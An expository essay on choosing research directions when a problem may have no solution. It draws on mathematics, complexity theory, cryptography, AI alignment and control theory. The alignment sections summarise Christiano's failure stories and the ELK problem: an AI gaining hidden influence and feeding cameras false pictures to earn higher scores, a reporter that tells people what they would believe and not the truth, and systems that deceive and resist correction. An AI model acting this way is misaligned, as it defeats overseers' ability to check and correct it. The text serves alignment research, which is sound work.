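# Choosing research directions when a problem may have no solution

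## What it means for a problem to have no solution

Researchers pose a problem by setting requirements, then look for something that meets them, such as a proof, an algorithm, a drug or a machine. Sometimes nothing does. Starting with the ancient Greeks, mathematicians searched for more than two thousand years for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that no such construction exists.

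A problem is *solvable* if something meets its stated requirements, whether or not anyone has found it. An *impossibility result*, such as Wantzel's theorem, is a proof that nothing can meet a stated set of requirements. A *refutation* is a proof or counterexample showing that the solution sought does not exist. Researchers rarely have a solution or a refutation when they commit to a problem. They may spend years on a question without knowing whether it has a solution, for example in cryptography, control theory, complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems need) and AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than people).

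### Five cases

People say "there is no solution" about five different situations:

1. The problem is impossible as stated. Nobody can trisect every angle with ruler and compass.
2. A solution exists, but only at an unacceptable cost. A computer trying a billion billion keys a second would eventually find any 256-bit encryption key, after something like 10⁵¹ years.
3. The accepted axioms do not settle the question. From the standard axioms of set theory, mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, which is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers.
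4. A solution exists, but nobody will have it before the answer is needed. A method that takes two days to compute tomorrow's weather may be perfectly correct.
5. The problem is too loosely stated to have an answer. Nobody can design "the best city" until somebody settles what it should be best at, and for whom.

No ruler-and-compass method trisects every angle, although some angles, such as a right angle, can be trisected. A general method would have to work for 60°, and trisecting that angle requires constructing the length cos 20°, a root of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. Each ruler-and-compass step amounts to solving an equation of degree two at most, and no sequence of such steps produces this root.

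The continuum hypothesis has no solution in a different sense. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can neither disprove it, as Kurt Gödel showed, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. Further work from these axioms therefore cannot settle it, though a mathematician may still argue for a new axiom. Mathematicians call such a statement "undecidable", but computer scientists use the word for a yes-or-no question that no algorithm answers correctly on every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for all programs, which is an impossibility result like the one for trisection.

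Whether a solution is too expensive or too late depends on circumstances, and a cheaper computer or a postponed deadline can change that. Neither would make it possible to trisect a 60° angle with ruler and compass.

### Cost, bounds and hardness

In complexity theory, an *upper bound* is a number of steps within which some method can finish, and a *lower bound* is a number that no method can beat. Take the multiplication of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The schoolbook method needs about n³ multiplications, which is an upper bound. The answer has n² entries, so every method needs at least about n² steps, which is a lower bound. For decades the smallest possible exponent was known only to lie somewhere between these bounds, and many researchers expected it to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI found a method with exponent 9/4, and on 24 November it proved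 that no method has a smaller exponent. For n = 1,000, counting only the power of n, the schoolbook method takes a billion steps, the new one takes about 5.6 million, and a method with exponent 2 would take a million. The upper and lower bounds now meet, so the problem of finding a method with exponent 2 has no solution. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) was more shocked by the lower bound than by the new method, because he had never expected the bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

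A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. It is in the class NP if some method can check a proposed solution that fast. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as an example, since filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody had proved this by late November 2026, 55 years after the question was first posed, according to Maier (2026) in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

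Cryptographers want certain problems to have no practical solution. The security of an encryption scheme rests on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved claim that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem with a feasible amount of computation. Such an assumption can weaken without the scheme breaking. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm against some problems on "module lattices", regular grids of points in many dimensions on which two US encryption standards depend. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, explained that if engineers scaled these standards up in a certain way, security against quantum attack would rise much more slowly than experts had believed. Against the standards at their present size, the new attack is far slower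 than known attacks, which are themselves impractical. The panel estimated that it would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, as Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The problem is therefore solvable, but only with an impractical amount of computation. The panel expects the attack to improve, but whether it will become practical is unknown.

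### Why failure is ambiguous

Suppose a team works on a problem for three years and doesn't find a solution. The team may have chosen a bad approach, the problem may be solvable but very hard, or it may have no solution. The team's notebooks could look much the same in all three cases.

In the autumn of 2026 several old questions were settled within weeks of each other, so we can now see why earlier attempts at them failed. One concerned the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had a method without random choices that ran in time n·α(n), where α is a function that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could store. They wanted to reduce the time to n. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz,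 spent roughly two years on this. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that achieves it, with the main ideas coming from an AI model. A solution had therefore existed while people were failing to find it. People who tried over the same decades to bring the exponent of matrix multiplication down to 2 had an equally discouraging record, but their problem had no solution.

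The third record of failure concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form, with n true-or-false variables, can come out true. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers found methods that reduced the base of that exponential but none that avoided exponential growth, and many came to work on the assumption that none exists. This assumption is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) describes it in plain terms as the claim that the time required for the least favourable input is exponential. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. About 25 years of failure to find such a method had looked like evidence that none existed.

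People can also blame a problem's difficulty for failures caused by a bad approach. Since the late 1970s, complexity theorists had regarded Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself. A long research programme called Geometric Complexity Theory aimed to prove one of the conjecture's consequences. When OpenAI and Anthropic proved the conjecture in November, Aaronson noted that neither proof used the programme's methods. Both proofs were more direct and ended with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the subject. The programme might still have succeeded, but its slow progress was little evidence of whether the conjecture was provable.

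Mathematicians can sometimes remove part of the ambiguity. A *barrier* is a proof that one family of methods cannot solve a problem, which leaves other methods open. Maier counts three barriers for P versus NP. Each explains why researchers using methods from that family failed, but their failure is not evidence about whether P equals NP.

### The problem and the need behind it

The new 3-SAT algorithms also show that a problem can be solved without meeting the practical need behind it. People wanted a fast way to decide whether large formulas can be satisfied. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* uses OpenAI's own parameters to calculate when its algorithm stops trying every assignment. The faster of the algorithm's two versions is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an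 input that large.

A need can also be met when the original problem has no solution, and this case matters more to anyone facing an impossibility result. Archimedes trisected angles using a ruler with two marks on it. The rules of the Greek problem did not allow the marks, but the method still works for a draughtsman who needs a third of an angle. Replacing a problem with a different one that may serve the same need is a *reframing*.

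Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a modern example in an essay on pessimism about AI safety, written for an Open Philanthropy contest. No general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves like a calculator. For any program T, we can write a second program that first runs T and then, if T stops, does arithmetic correctly. The second program behaves like a calculator only if T stops, so a method that could always recognise calculators could also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Reliable calculators are still common, because their makers only had to build one program simple enough to check.

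The two authors use calculators to show that a similar theorem, about deciding whether AI programs are safe, has limited reach. But they also think the comparison is limited, because a calculator's maker can keep out arbitrary computation, whereas a highly intelligent system can plausibly carry out any computation. The burden is therefore on the system's builders to show that they can restrict it.

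### What people dispute about alignment

Opinions on alignment vary widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that for most of the 2010s many people working on AI feared humanity might have to solve alignment on the first try or face extinction, and that some researchers now believe the work is mostly done. Others suspect that it cannot be done. Some of this disagreement comes from interpreting the same facts differently, but much of it comes from people having different cases of "no solution" in mind.

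The phrase "solvable in principle" causes much of the confusion. Taken literally, it means only that an aligned AI is logically possible, whether or not humans could ever find it. Denying this is a very strong claim, because it means that no possible world contains such a system. Asserting it is a weak claim, because it could be true even if the laws of physics, or decisions people have already made, leave no way to get from the present world to an aligned AI. Someone who says "of course it is solvable in principle" has ruled out only the kind of impossibility that applies to trisecting an arbitrary angle with compass and straightedge. A listener may take the remark as reassurance about the next ten years, but the speaker has made no claim about them.

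In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that aligning superhuman systems was a solvable problem, open to ordinary experimental science, but that the field was not on track to solve it if such systems arrived soon. These views are consistent, because a problem can have a solution that nobody finds in time.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that provably safe AI is impossible. Their first premise is that no intelligent system can know the outcome of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates. If a simple procedure could certify that a system will behave safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself and know the outcome in advance, so no such procedure can exist. They don't prove the first premise but rely on its intuitive appeal. They also concede that the argument does not apply to predictions that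 are merely probable, since a person can be fairly sure of not eating ice cream tonight without thinking it over. An engineer who would accept a low, measured chance of failure is therefore working on a different problem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would still want a proof that the measurement's margin of error holds, and they know of no reliable way to get one.

Whether a problem has a solution therefore depends on the standard for solving it. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* lists several standards that a solution need not meet. One is safety at all scales, which would let people safely build ever more capable systems. Another is permanent safety, meaning that nobody ever loses control. A third is "fully competitive" safety, which would let careful developers keep pace with extremely incautious ones. A method could work and still fail this third standard because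 it is too expensive for anyone in a race to use. Remmelt, who coordinates the training programme AI Safety Camp, suggests that the control problem may be unsolvable because no method can safely contain the worldwide feedback effects of self-sufficient learning machines. This comes close to denying that permanent safety is possible, but Carlsmith could accept it and still think that the problem as he defines it has a solution.

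In *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, Nate Sharpe objects to the wording of the problem. He asks whom an AI should be aligned to, since individual users, shareholders, democratic majorities, developers and objective morality are all candidates and their demands conflict. He adds that people and AI systems will keep changing, so alignment resembles a marriage or an alliance between states, which the parties maintain and never finish. His first point places alignment, as people usually state it, among the problems too vague to have an answer. His second point is weaker, because engineers have long had solutions to problems of upkeep. A *feedback controller* measures what a system is doing, compares this with a target and adjusts the system to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with a boiler, and it solves the heating problem even though the house never stays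 warm by itself. One commenter made much the same reply to Sharpe, saying that an automated system that was good at managing, maintaining and negotiating would count as a solution. The commenter added that people who speak of solving alignment either leave the question "to whom?" out of the problem or assume that the target is objective morality.

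## Stating the problem so that it can be solved or refuted

Sharpe and his commenter could not settle their argument because they had not agreed on what a solution to alignment would have to do. Wantzel could prove trisection impossible only because the Greek rules fixed what a geometer may do with ruler and compass. Anyone starting on a problem that may have no solution should therefore first write a *success condition*, a statement of what a solution must achieve that is precise enough for people to recognise a failure. They can then build candidate solutions and look for a counterexample to each one, or for a reason why every candidate must fail.

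### How cryptographers defined secrecy

Cryptographers worked without such a condition until the early 1980s. In *Proofs Probable*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Mihir Bellare finds it amazing that in 2,000 years nobody had seriously asked what it means to break a cryptographic system. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, says in the same article that much of the earlier work was heuristic, and that security is tricky because it requires showing that somebody else cannot do something.

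In a scheme like RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a published function, but only the owner of a secret can feasibly undo it. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) pointed out in *Probabilistic Encryption* that this is not enough, because a function that is hard to undo for a random number might be easy to undo for an English sentence. The function might also leak part of a message even if it hides the message as a whole. Their example was a card game played over the telephone, which fails if a player can learn the colour of a hidden card. Richard Lipton had already found that a proposed scheme for such a game leaked one bit of information about the hidden cards.

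Goldwasser and Micali defined security by comparing two games. In the first, somebody draws a message at random and an adversary has to guess some fact about it, such as the suit of a card, without seeing anything. The adversary knows how likely each message is, so the best strategy is to name the most likely answer, which wins with some probability p. In the second game, the adversary studies the encryption method, chooses which fact to guess, and then receives an encryption of the message. The scheme is *semantically secure* if no adversary with feasible computing power can win the second game noticeably more often than p. More precisely, let k be the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys. For every polynomial Q, an adversary who wins with probability above p + 1/Q(k), on more than a negligible share of keys, needs a circuit whose size grows faster than any polynomial in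 k.

Suppose a message is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. An adversary who always guesses "yes" is right 70% of the time. Plain RSA always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the published function, compare the results with the intercepted ciphertext, and be right every time. Plain RSA therefore fails the definition, even though nobody knows how to undo its function.

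To pass, a scheme has to use randomness when it encrypts. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the receiver publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a second number y. To send a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends the remainder when x² is divided by n. To send a 1, the sender uses y·x² instead. With the toy values n = 77 and y = 6, a 0 might be sent as 4 or 9 and a 1 as 24 or 54. The receiver knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and that a square not divisible by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. Since 24 leaves 3, it must stand for a 1. When n is very large, nobody knows a fast way to tell a 0 from a 1 without the secret primes.

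The definition made it possible to prove something about every feasible eavesdropper, including those nobody had imagined. Suppose an eavesdropper's program outputs 1 on 60% of the encryptions of one 100-bit message and on 50% of the encryptions of another. We can turn the first message into the second by changing one bit at a time, in at most 100 steps. How often the program outputs 1 changes by ten percentage points in total, so at least one step changes it by a tenth of a point or more. At that step, the program distinguishes, slightly better than chance, whether a single number stands for a 0 or a 1. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that nobody can feasibly do this, which rules out such a program. They then proved that any scheme whose encryptions nobody can feasibly tell apart in this way is semantically secure.

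The proof still depends on an unproved hardness assumption, and it covers only an adversary who does nothing more than eavesdrop. Cryptographers later defined stricter games in which the adversary can also have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted.

### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano ran the language-model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. His *My research methodology* (2021) calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. To succeed, he must find a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how it produces such an AI. The algorithm must also be competitive, meaning that it costs little more than ordinary training and produces systems about as capable.

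Under this worst-case standard, one plausible story of how an algorithm could fail is enough to reject it. Christiano put the odds of meeting the standard at 25–50% and thought its strictness might make the research faster. Thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and a researcher can use very simple imaginary cases because the algorithm has to work in those too.

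The work goes round in a loop, which Christiano also described to Daniel Filan in an interview for the podcast AXRP:

1. Take the best available algorithm and tell a story in which it leads to disaster. The story usually includes a sketch of the program that the AI might have learned, some facts about its world, and a reason why training would produce this program.
2. Strip the story down to the simplest conditions that still lead to disaster, and add detail to these to see whether they contradict each other or anything known about the world.
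3. If the story holds up, design an algorithm that handles this case, and look for a new story.
4. If no story comes to mind, specify the algorithm more precisely, which makes failures easier to find. If there is still no story, build the algorithm and test it.

Christiano's first example is training on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action, people score the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan with the best expected score. In the failure story, the AI has a better model of the world than the scorers do. It finds a plan to gain influence in ways they can't see and use it to feed the cameras false pictures, which score higher than any real future would. Christiano didn't know whether this would ever happen, but it contradicted nothing he knew, so he rejected the algorithm.

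The next proposal, *iterated amplification*, gives the scorers AI assistants that break hard questions into easier ones. In its failure story, gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors, might find a model that also predicts events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. The search for that model might be too large to divide into pieces that assistants could carry out. People would then have to use the model without being able to check whether a plan corrupted the cameras, or fall behind competitors who used it.

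*Imitative generalization* is meant to avoid this by searching only among models that people can understand with help from assistants, and choosing one that lets them predict the same videos. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video data directly off the simulated atoms. People who adopted its model could predict every pixel. But adding a fact such as which atoms make up a person would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave that fact out.

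This story turned out to be inconsistent, because the AI's own computer is part of the world and no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself. Christiano's own rules therefore excluded the story, but he soon revised it. He replaced the atoms with a model that is merely lower-level than human concepts, or simpler but alien, and the same difficulty came back without the contradiction. The consistency check had only removed an unnecessary detail, so he returned to repairing the algorithm.

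When every algorithm fails and no new idea comes, Christiano looks for what the failure stories have in common and tries to combine them into one account of why alignment could be impossible. He counts this as another way to succeed. He argues that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand clearly why they can't. A general failure story would identify the hard case and any facts about real AI systems that a working method would have to rely on. Experimenters could then test whether those facts hold. The story would fall short of an impossibility result, because it would be informal and apply only to the worst case.

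### Eliciting latent knowledge

The method's main product is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) draws from the camera stories. An AI operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. Part of it, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose video looks best. In some of these videos, the diamond appears safe only because somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account, and in this sense it "knows" about the tampering. The task is to train a second part, the *reporter*, to use what the predictor knows to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

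The obvious way to train the reporter, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, would reward two very different reporters equally. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while the *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever the person is right but differ in the cases that matter, where tampering fools the person.

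Christiano and colleagues describe the research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a world in which the method yields a bad reporter. The breaker may assume anything that is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely. To win, the breaker has to show that the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer although the AI knows better. The report works through many rounds, including these:

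| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on cases that people can judge with confidence | The human simulator gives the same answers in all of them |
| Have one person run the vault, try to fool the others, and supply the true answers | The reporter simulates a person who thinks of every human trick, and misses tricks beyond human knowledge |
| Use AI assistants to extend human knowledge first | Giving people all the predictor's knowledge may take far more computing than training the predictor did |
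| Have people adopt the best model of the world that a search can find | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |
| Penalise complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalise reporters that rely on the last steps of the prediction, where the video appears | The predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true |

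In the last counterexample, a careful robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. When he rigs it, the predictor may not yet have determined whether he will steal the diamond, but it can already predict that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early could use that prediction and report that the diamond is there.

The counterexample about AI assistants depends on the demand for competitiveness, so a builder with unlimited compute could ignore the counterexample. It is therefore evidence against finding a solution that uses little compute, but not evidence that people could never learn what the predictor knows.

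In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center opened the game to the public. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that handled all the counterexamples published so far, forcing the breaker to find a new one. A proposal could earn $50,000 if it was new to the Center and was either promising enough or needed a new idea to break. Because an entrant could win with a method that failed, the Center could reward progress on a problem that might have no solution.

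*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. The Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It also published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter's answers be required to change gradually. For example, in a series of thefts, a robber might put up a screen with a fake picture in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both. A human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", and training could penalise this jump. The Center's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as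 a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would barely change the predictor but would greatly change the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump as well.

Most entrants explored approaches that the Center had already considered. This suggests that there might be only a few basic ideas available, but it is much weaker evidence than 197 independent searches would have been, because the entrants worked from the same report and list of counterexamples.

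Christiano had told Filan that by the end of 2022 he would probably know whether the theoretical work was going anywhere. The contest produced neither an algorithm without a failure story nor a general account of why none can exist. The Center continued with a different approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, and another research group, EleutherAI, started its own project on the problem.

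### Objections to the method

Christiano's success condition is much less precise than Goldwasser and Micali's. A theorist who claims that an algorithm is slow on some network can write down the network's every point and link, but nobody can write down a whole world. Christiano and colleagues also have no formal definition of what an AI "knows". The Center admitted that it made many fuzzy judgment calls in the contest and that its standards differed somewhat between the first half and the second.

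Christiano replies that modern cryptography began the same way. Its founders told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. He adds that people can make a failure story exact in the parts that matter, for instance by fully specifying the AI's reasoning procedure. This is a good answer for ELK because the counterexamples are clear-cut. If the predictor has forecast the diamond's theft and the reporter's output is that the diamond is in the room, that output is wrong under any reasonable definition of knowledge.

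That answer is weaker when a researcher has to decide whether to abandon an approach. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he knows that a failure story is good enough. Shah recalled that years earlier people had raised a case that was hard for iterated amplification: translating between two languages with the help of people who each know only one. Christiano said that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. But he recalled discussing the translation case in about 2016 and still thinking until mid-2017 that something like amplification might work without many big changes. He was busy with applied work for part of this time. He also said that he had not yet been clear about what safety in the worst case required, which a sharper success condition would have helped to clarify.

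Other critics think the standard is too high. They argue that any algorithm will go wrong under some conditions, and that real neural networks don't simulate atoms. Some told Christiano that he would make no progress for years and then give up. He answers that a large, messy network probably contains pieces of simple reasoning, so a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on the whole network. He and his colleagues also fear that a method that works on AI of human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Still, he calls feasibility one of his biggest concerns about this approach.

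The high standard makes success more informative than failure. An algorithm that worked in every plausible story would be worth building, but one that fails in an imaginary world might still work on every network anyone actually trains. Christiano told Filan that existing methods, carried out well, might be enough. So even a convincing argument that worst-case ELK has no solution would leave the practical problem open.

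Christiano's intuition behind the project was that egregious misalignment is an extreme and somewhat strange failure that people should be able to avoid. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group much more pessimistic about alignment, replied that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody could describe a design that avoids it in enough detail for an ordinary programmer to start writing the code. Another commenter observed that most possible bridges would collapse too, yet new bridges rarely do. Yudkowsky answered that this comparison relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stays up.

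Christiano reworded his post but kept his view. He compared the failure to opening a malicious file that makes the computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. This may happen by default if programmers take no precautions, but they should be able to rule it out by writing the code correctly. He also denied that what happens by default when optimising for almost anything must also happen by default when people try to build useful AI. He did not claim that the failure was easy to avoid. Most of his optimism about the future came from thinking that improvised methods might work for long enough for early AI systems to change the situation.

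Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had strong evidence about whether the problem could be solved. Christiano could not provide the sketch that Yudkowsky asked for, but a solution can exist before anyone can sketch it. For example, linear programming, which means finding the best plan under limits written as linear inequalities, had no known polynomial-time method until Leonid Khachiyan found one in 1979. Christiano's confidence rested largely on his sense that the failure comes from an avoidable mistake in designing software. He did not extend this confidence to bridges. He wrote that if somebody asked him whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stands even in the worst case, his first reaction would be to wonder why that would be possible.

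## Testing solvability before starting: control theory

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued from intuition because neither could calculate whether a solution existed. Control engineers often can calculate this before designing anything. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback controllers such as the thermostat, includes tests that they can apply to a machine's equations, sometimes in a minute with pencil and paper.

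### Kalman's rank test

Many machines roughly follow a linear equation, x′ = Ax + Bu, near their normal operating point. The state x is a list of n numbers describing the machine, such as its position and speed, and x′ is their rate of change. The input u is whatever the controller can adjust, such as the force of a motor. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input affects it.

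The system is *controllable* if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman showed that this is true exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning its columns point in n independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately. The later columns are the directions in which the system's own motion then carries that push.

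In a system with two state variables and A = diag(1, 2), x₁ grows like eᵗ and x₂ like e²ᵗ when there is no input. If B = (1, 0), then AB = (1, 0), and the matrix [B AB] has rank only 1. The input never enters the second equation, x₂′ = 2x₂. If time is in seconds, any error in x₂ doubles every 0.35 seconds whatever the controller does. An engineer who sees this can stop looking for a better controller and add a second motor that acts on x₂.

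If B = (1, 1), then AB = (1, 2), and the rank is 2. One input can now control both variables, even though it pushes them equally, because they grow at different rates. For example, the rule u = 6x₁ − 12x₂ brings both back to zero from any starting point. If they grew at the same rate, the rank would be 1 again, and the input could not affect the difference between them.

Whether rank 1 makes the problem unsolvable depends on the goal. If the 2 in A were −2, B = (1, 0) would still give rank 1, but x₂ would decay to zero without any control. An engineer could then make the system settle at zero, but still couldn't steer it to an arbitrary state.

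A system that passes the test may still be impractical to control. With B = (1, 0.001), the rank is 2, so a solution exists. But getting the same behaviour as before requires the rule u = 6x₁ − 12,000x₂, which may need a motor that nobody can build.

A computer can apply the test to large systems too. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) lists controllability among the questions an algorithm can decide in polynomial time.

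### Bode's integral and the X-29

Engineers usually want more than a system that settles eventually. They want the controller to suppress disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and here they face a limit that Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs found in the 1940s. For a disturbance of frequency ω, let the *sensitivity* S be the size of its effect with feedback divided by its size without. A value of 0.1 means that feedback cuts the effect to a tenth, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. For a system with one input and one output, whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, every linear controller that stabilises it satisfies

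∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles).

An unstable pole is a rate at which the system diverges without control, such as the 1 and the 2 in the example above. If the system has none, the integral is zero, so suppression at some frequencies has to be balanced by amplification at others. Unstable poles make the integral positive, so the amplification outweighs the suppression.

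Suppose an engineer wants to cut disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second (rad/s), about one cycle every six seconds. This contributes ln 0.1 = −2.3 to the integral. If the system is stable and the engineer spreads the compensating +2.3 evenly between 1 and 10 rad/s, disturbances in that range grow by 29%. If the system has an unstable pole at 1 rad/s, the engineer must spread another 3.14 over the same range, and disturbances there grow by 83%. If the controller for this unstable system can act only up to 4 rad/s, disturbances between 1 and 4 rad/s grow sixfold.

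In the printed version of his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) called the quantity in the integral "dirt" and compared a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt around but never get rid of it. Some theorists had replied that a designer can spread the dirt as thinly as desired because the range of frequencies is infinite. Stein answered that this requires the machine to respond exactly as designed at very high frequencies, which no real machine does. He called the frequency up to which a machine does respond as designed its *available bandwidth*.

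Stein's simplest example is balancing a stick on the hand. If the mass is at the top, the unstable pole is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length. Stein put a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12 rad/s, the integral implies that a person balancing a one-metre stick must amplify disturbances at some frequency by a factor of at least 2.3. For a ten-centimetre stick the minimum is about 13, so even a very small error makes the stick fall.

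The X-29 was an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to reduce drag and weight, but this made it very unstable at subsonic speeds. In the worst conditions, a small pitching motion doubled in about 140 milliseconds, according to *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986).

Military standards required a *phase margin* of 45°. The phase margin is the extra lag that a control loop can tolerate, at the frequency where its gain is one, before it becomes unstable. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives a model of the X-29 in fast, low flight that has a margin of 35° at 14.3 rad/s. An unexpected delay of 43 milliseconds would use up that margin, whereas a margin of 45° at the same frequency would allow 55 milliseconds.

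Stein, who worked at Honeywell, the supplier of the aircraft's control system, estimated the best possible result without designing a controller. He took the unstable pole p as 6 rad/s and the available bandwidth Ωₐ as 40 rad/s, and asked for good suppression of disturbances up to Ω₁ = 3 rad/s. He assumed that the sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays level at its peak M up to Ωₐ, and is 1 beyond that. Bode's integral then gives

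M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ] = exp[(18.8 + 3)/40] ≈ 1.73.

Stein puts the peak at about 1.75. A peak of at most 1.31 would guarantee a 45° phase margin, but would require an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, twice what the aircraft had. When Stein turned his idealised curve into a buildable control loop, the largest phase margin he got was 35°.

The design teams had not made this calculation. They used automated methods to search for the best controller, and discovered only at the last moment that the aircraft was almost too unstable for its hardware. In a lecture passage that Grauer quotes, Stein recalled that the teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong.

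No team found a controller that met the standard, and the aircraft flew only because it got what Stein calls "special specification relief", a weaker requirement for this one aircraft. To compensate, the test team measured the margins from flight data. Whenever the data differed unexpectedly from the predictions, they stopped extending the range of speeds and altitudes until they understood why. Gera reports that in early flights the measured phase margins were within 3° of the predicted ones. The X-29 programme made 374 flights without an accident. For later aircraft, Stein suggested that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, compared with less than seven times for the X-29.

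Stein's calculation was a good warning, but it did not prove a 45° margin impossible. A low sensitivity peak guarantees a good phase margin, but a higher peak doesn't rule one out. One of Grauer's models, for a gentler flight condition, has a peak of 1.8 and a phase margin of exactly 45°.

Stein thought that the aircraft's hardware determined the bandwidth figure, mainly through the bending of the fuselage and the speed of the computer. Grauer confirmed the figure but found that this explanation was wrong. The fuselage began to bend at about 70 rad/s, and the true limit came from the control law and the motors that moved the control surfaces. A designer who had started from the motors' 20 rad/s would have calculated a peak of 3 and judged the aircraft far less controllable than it was.

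Grauer showed the opposite error with the X-59, a new NASA aircraft built to make a quieter sonic boom. An estimate based on its hardware alone was too optimistic. The aircraft's engineers also lowered their margin requirements, which they had taken from standards meant to cover a military aircraft's whole service life. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set limits for a design.

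### When the model is slightly wrong

Kalman's test and Bode's integral apply to linear equations, which place no limit on the size or speed of the input, whereas real inputs are limited. For example, the system x′ = x + u passes Kalman's test. But if u must stay between −1 and 1, no controller can bring x back once it exceeds 1, because x keeps growing even when u = −1.

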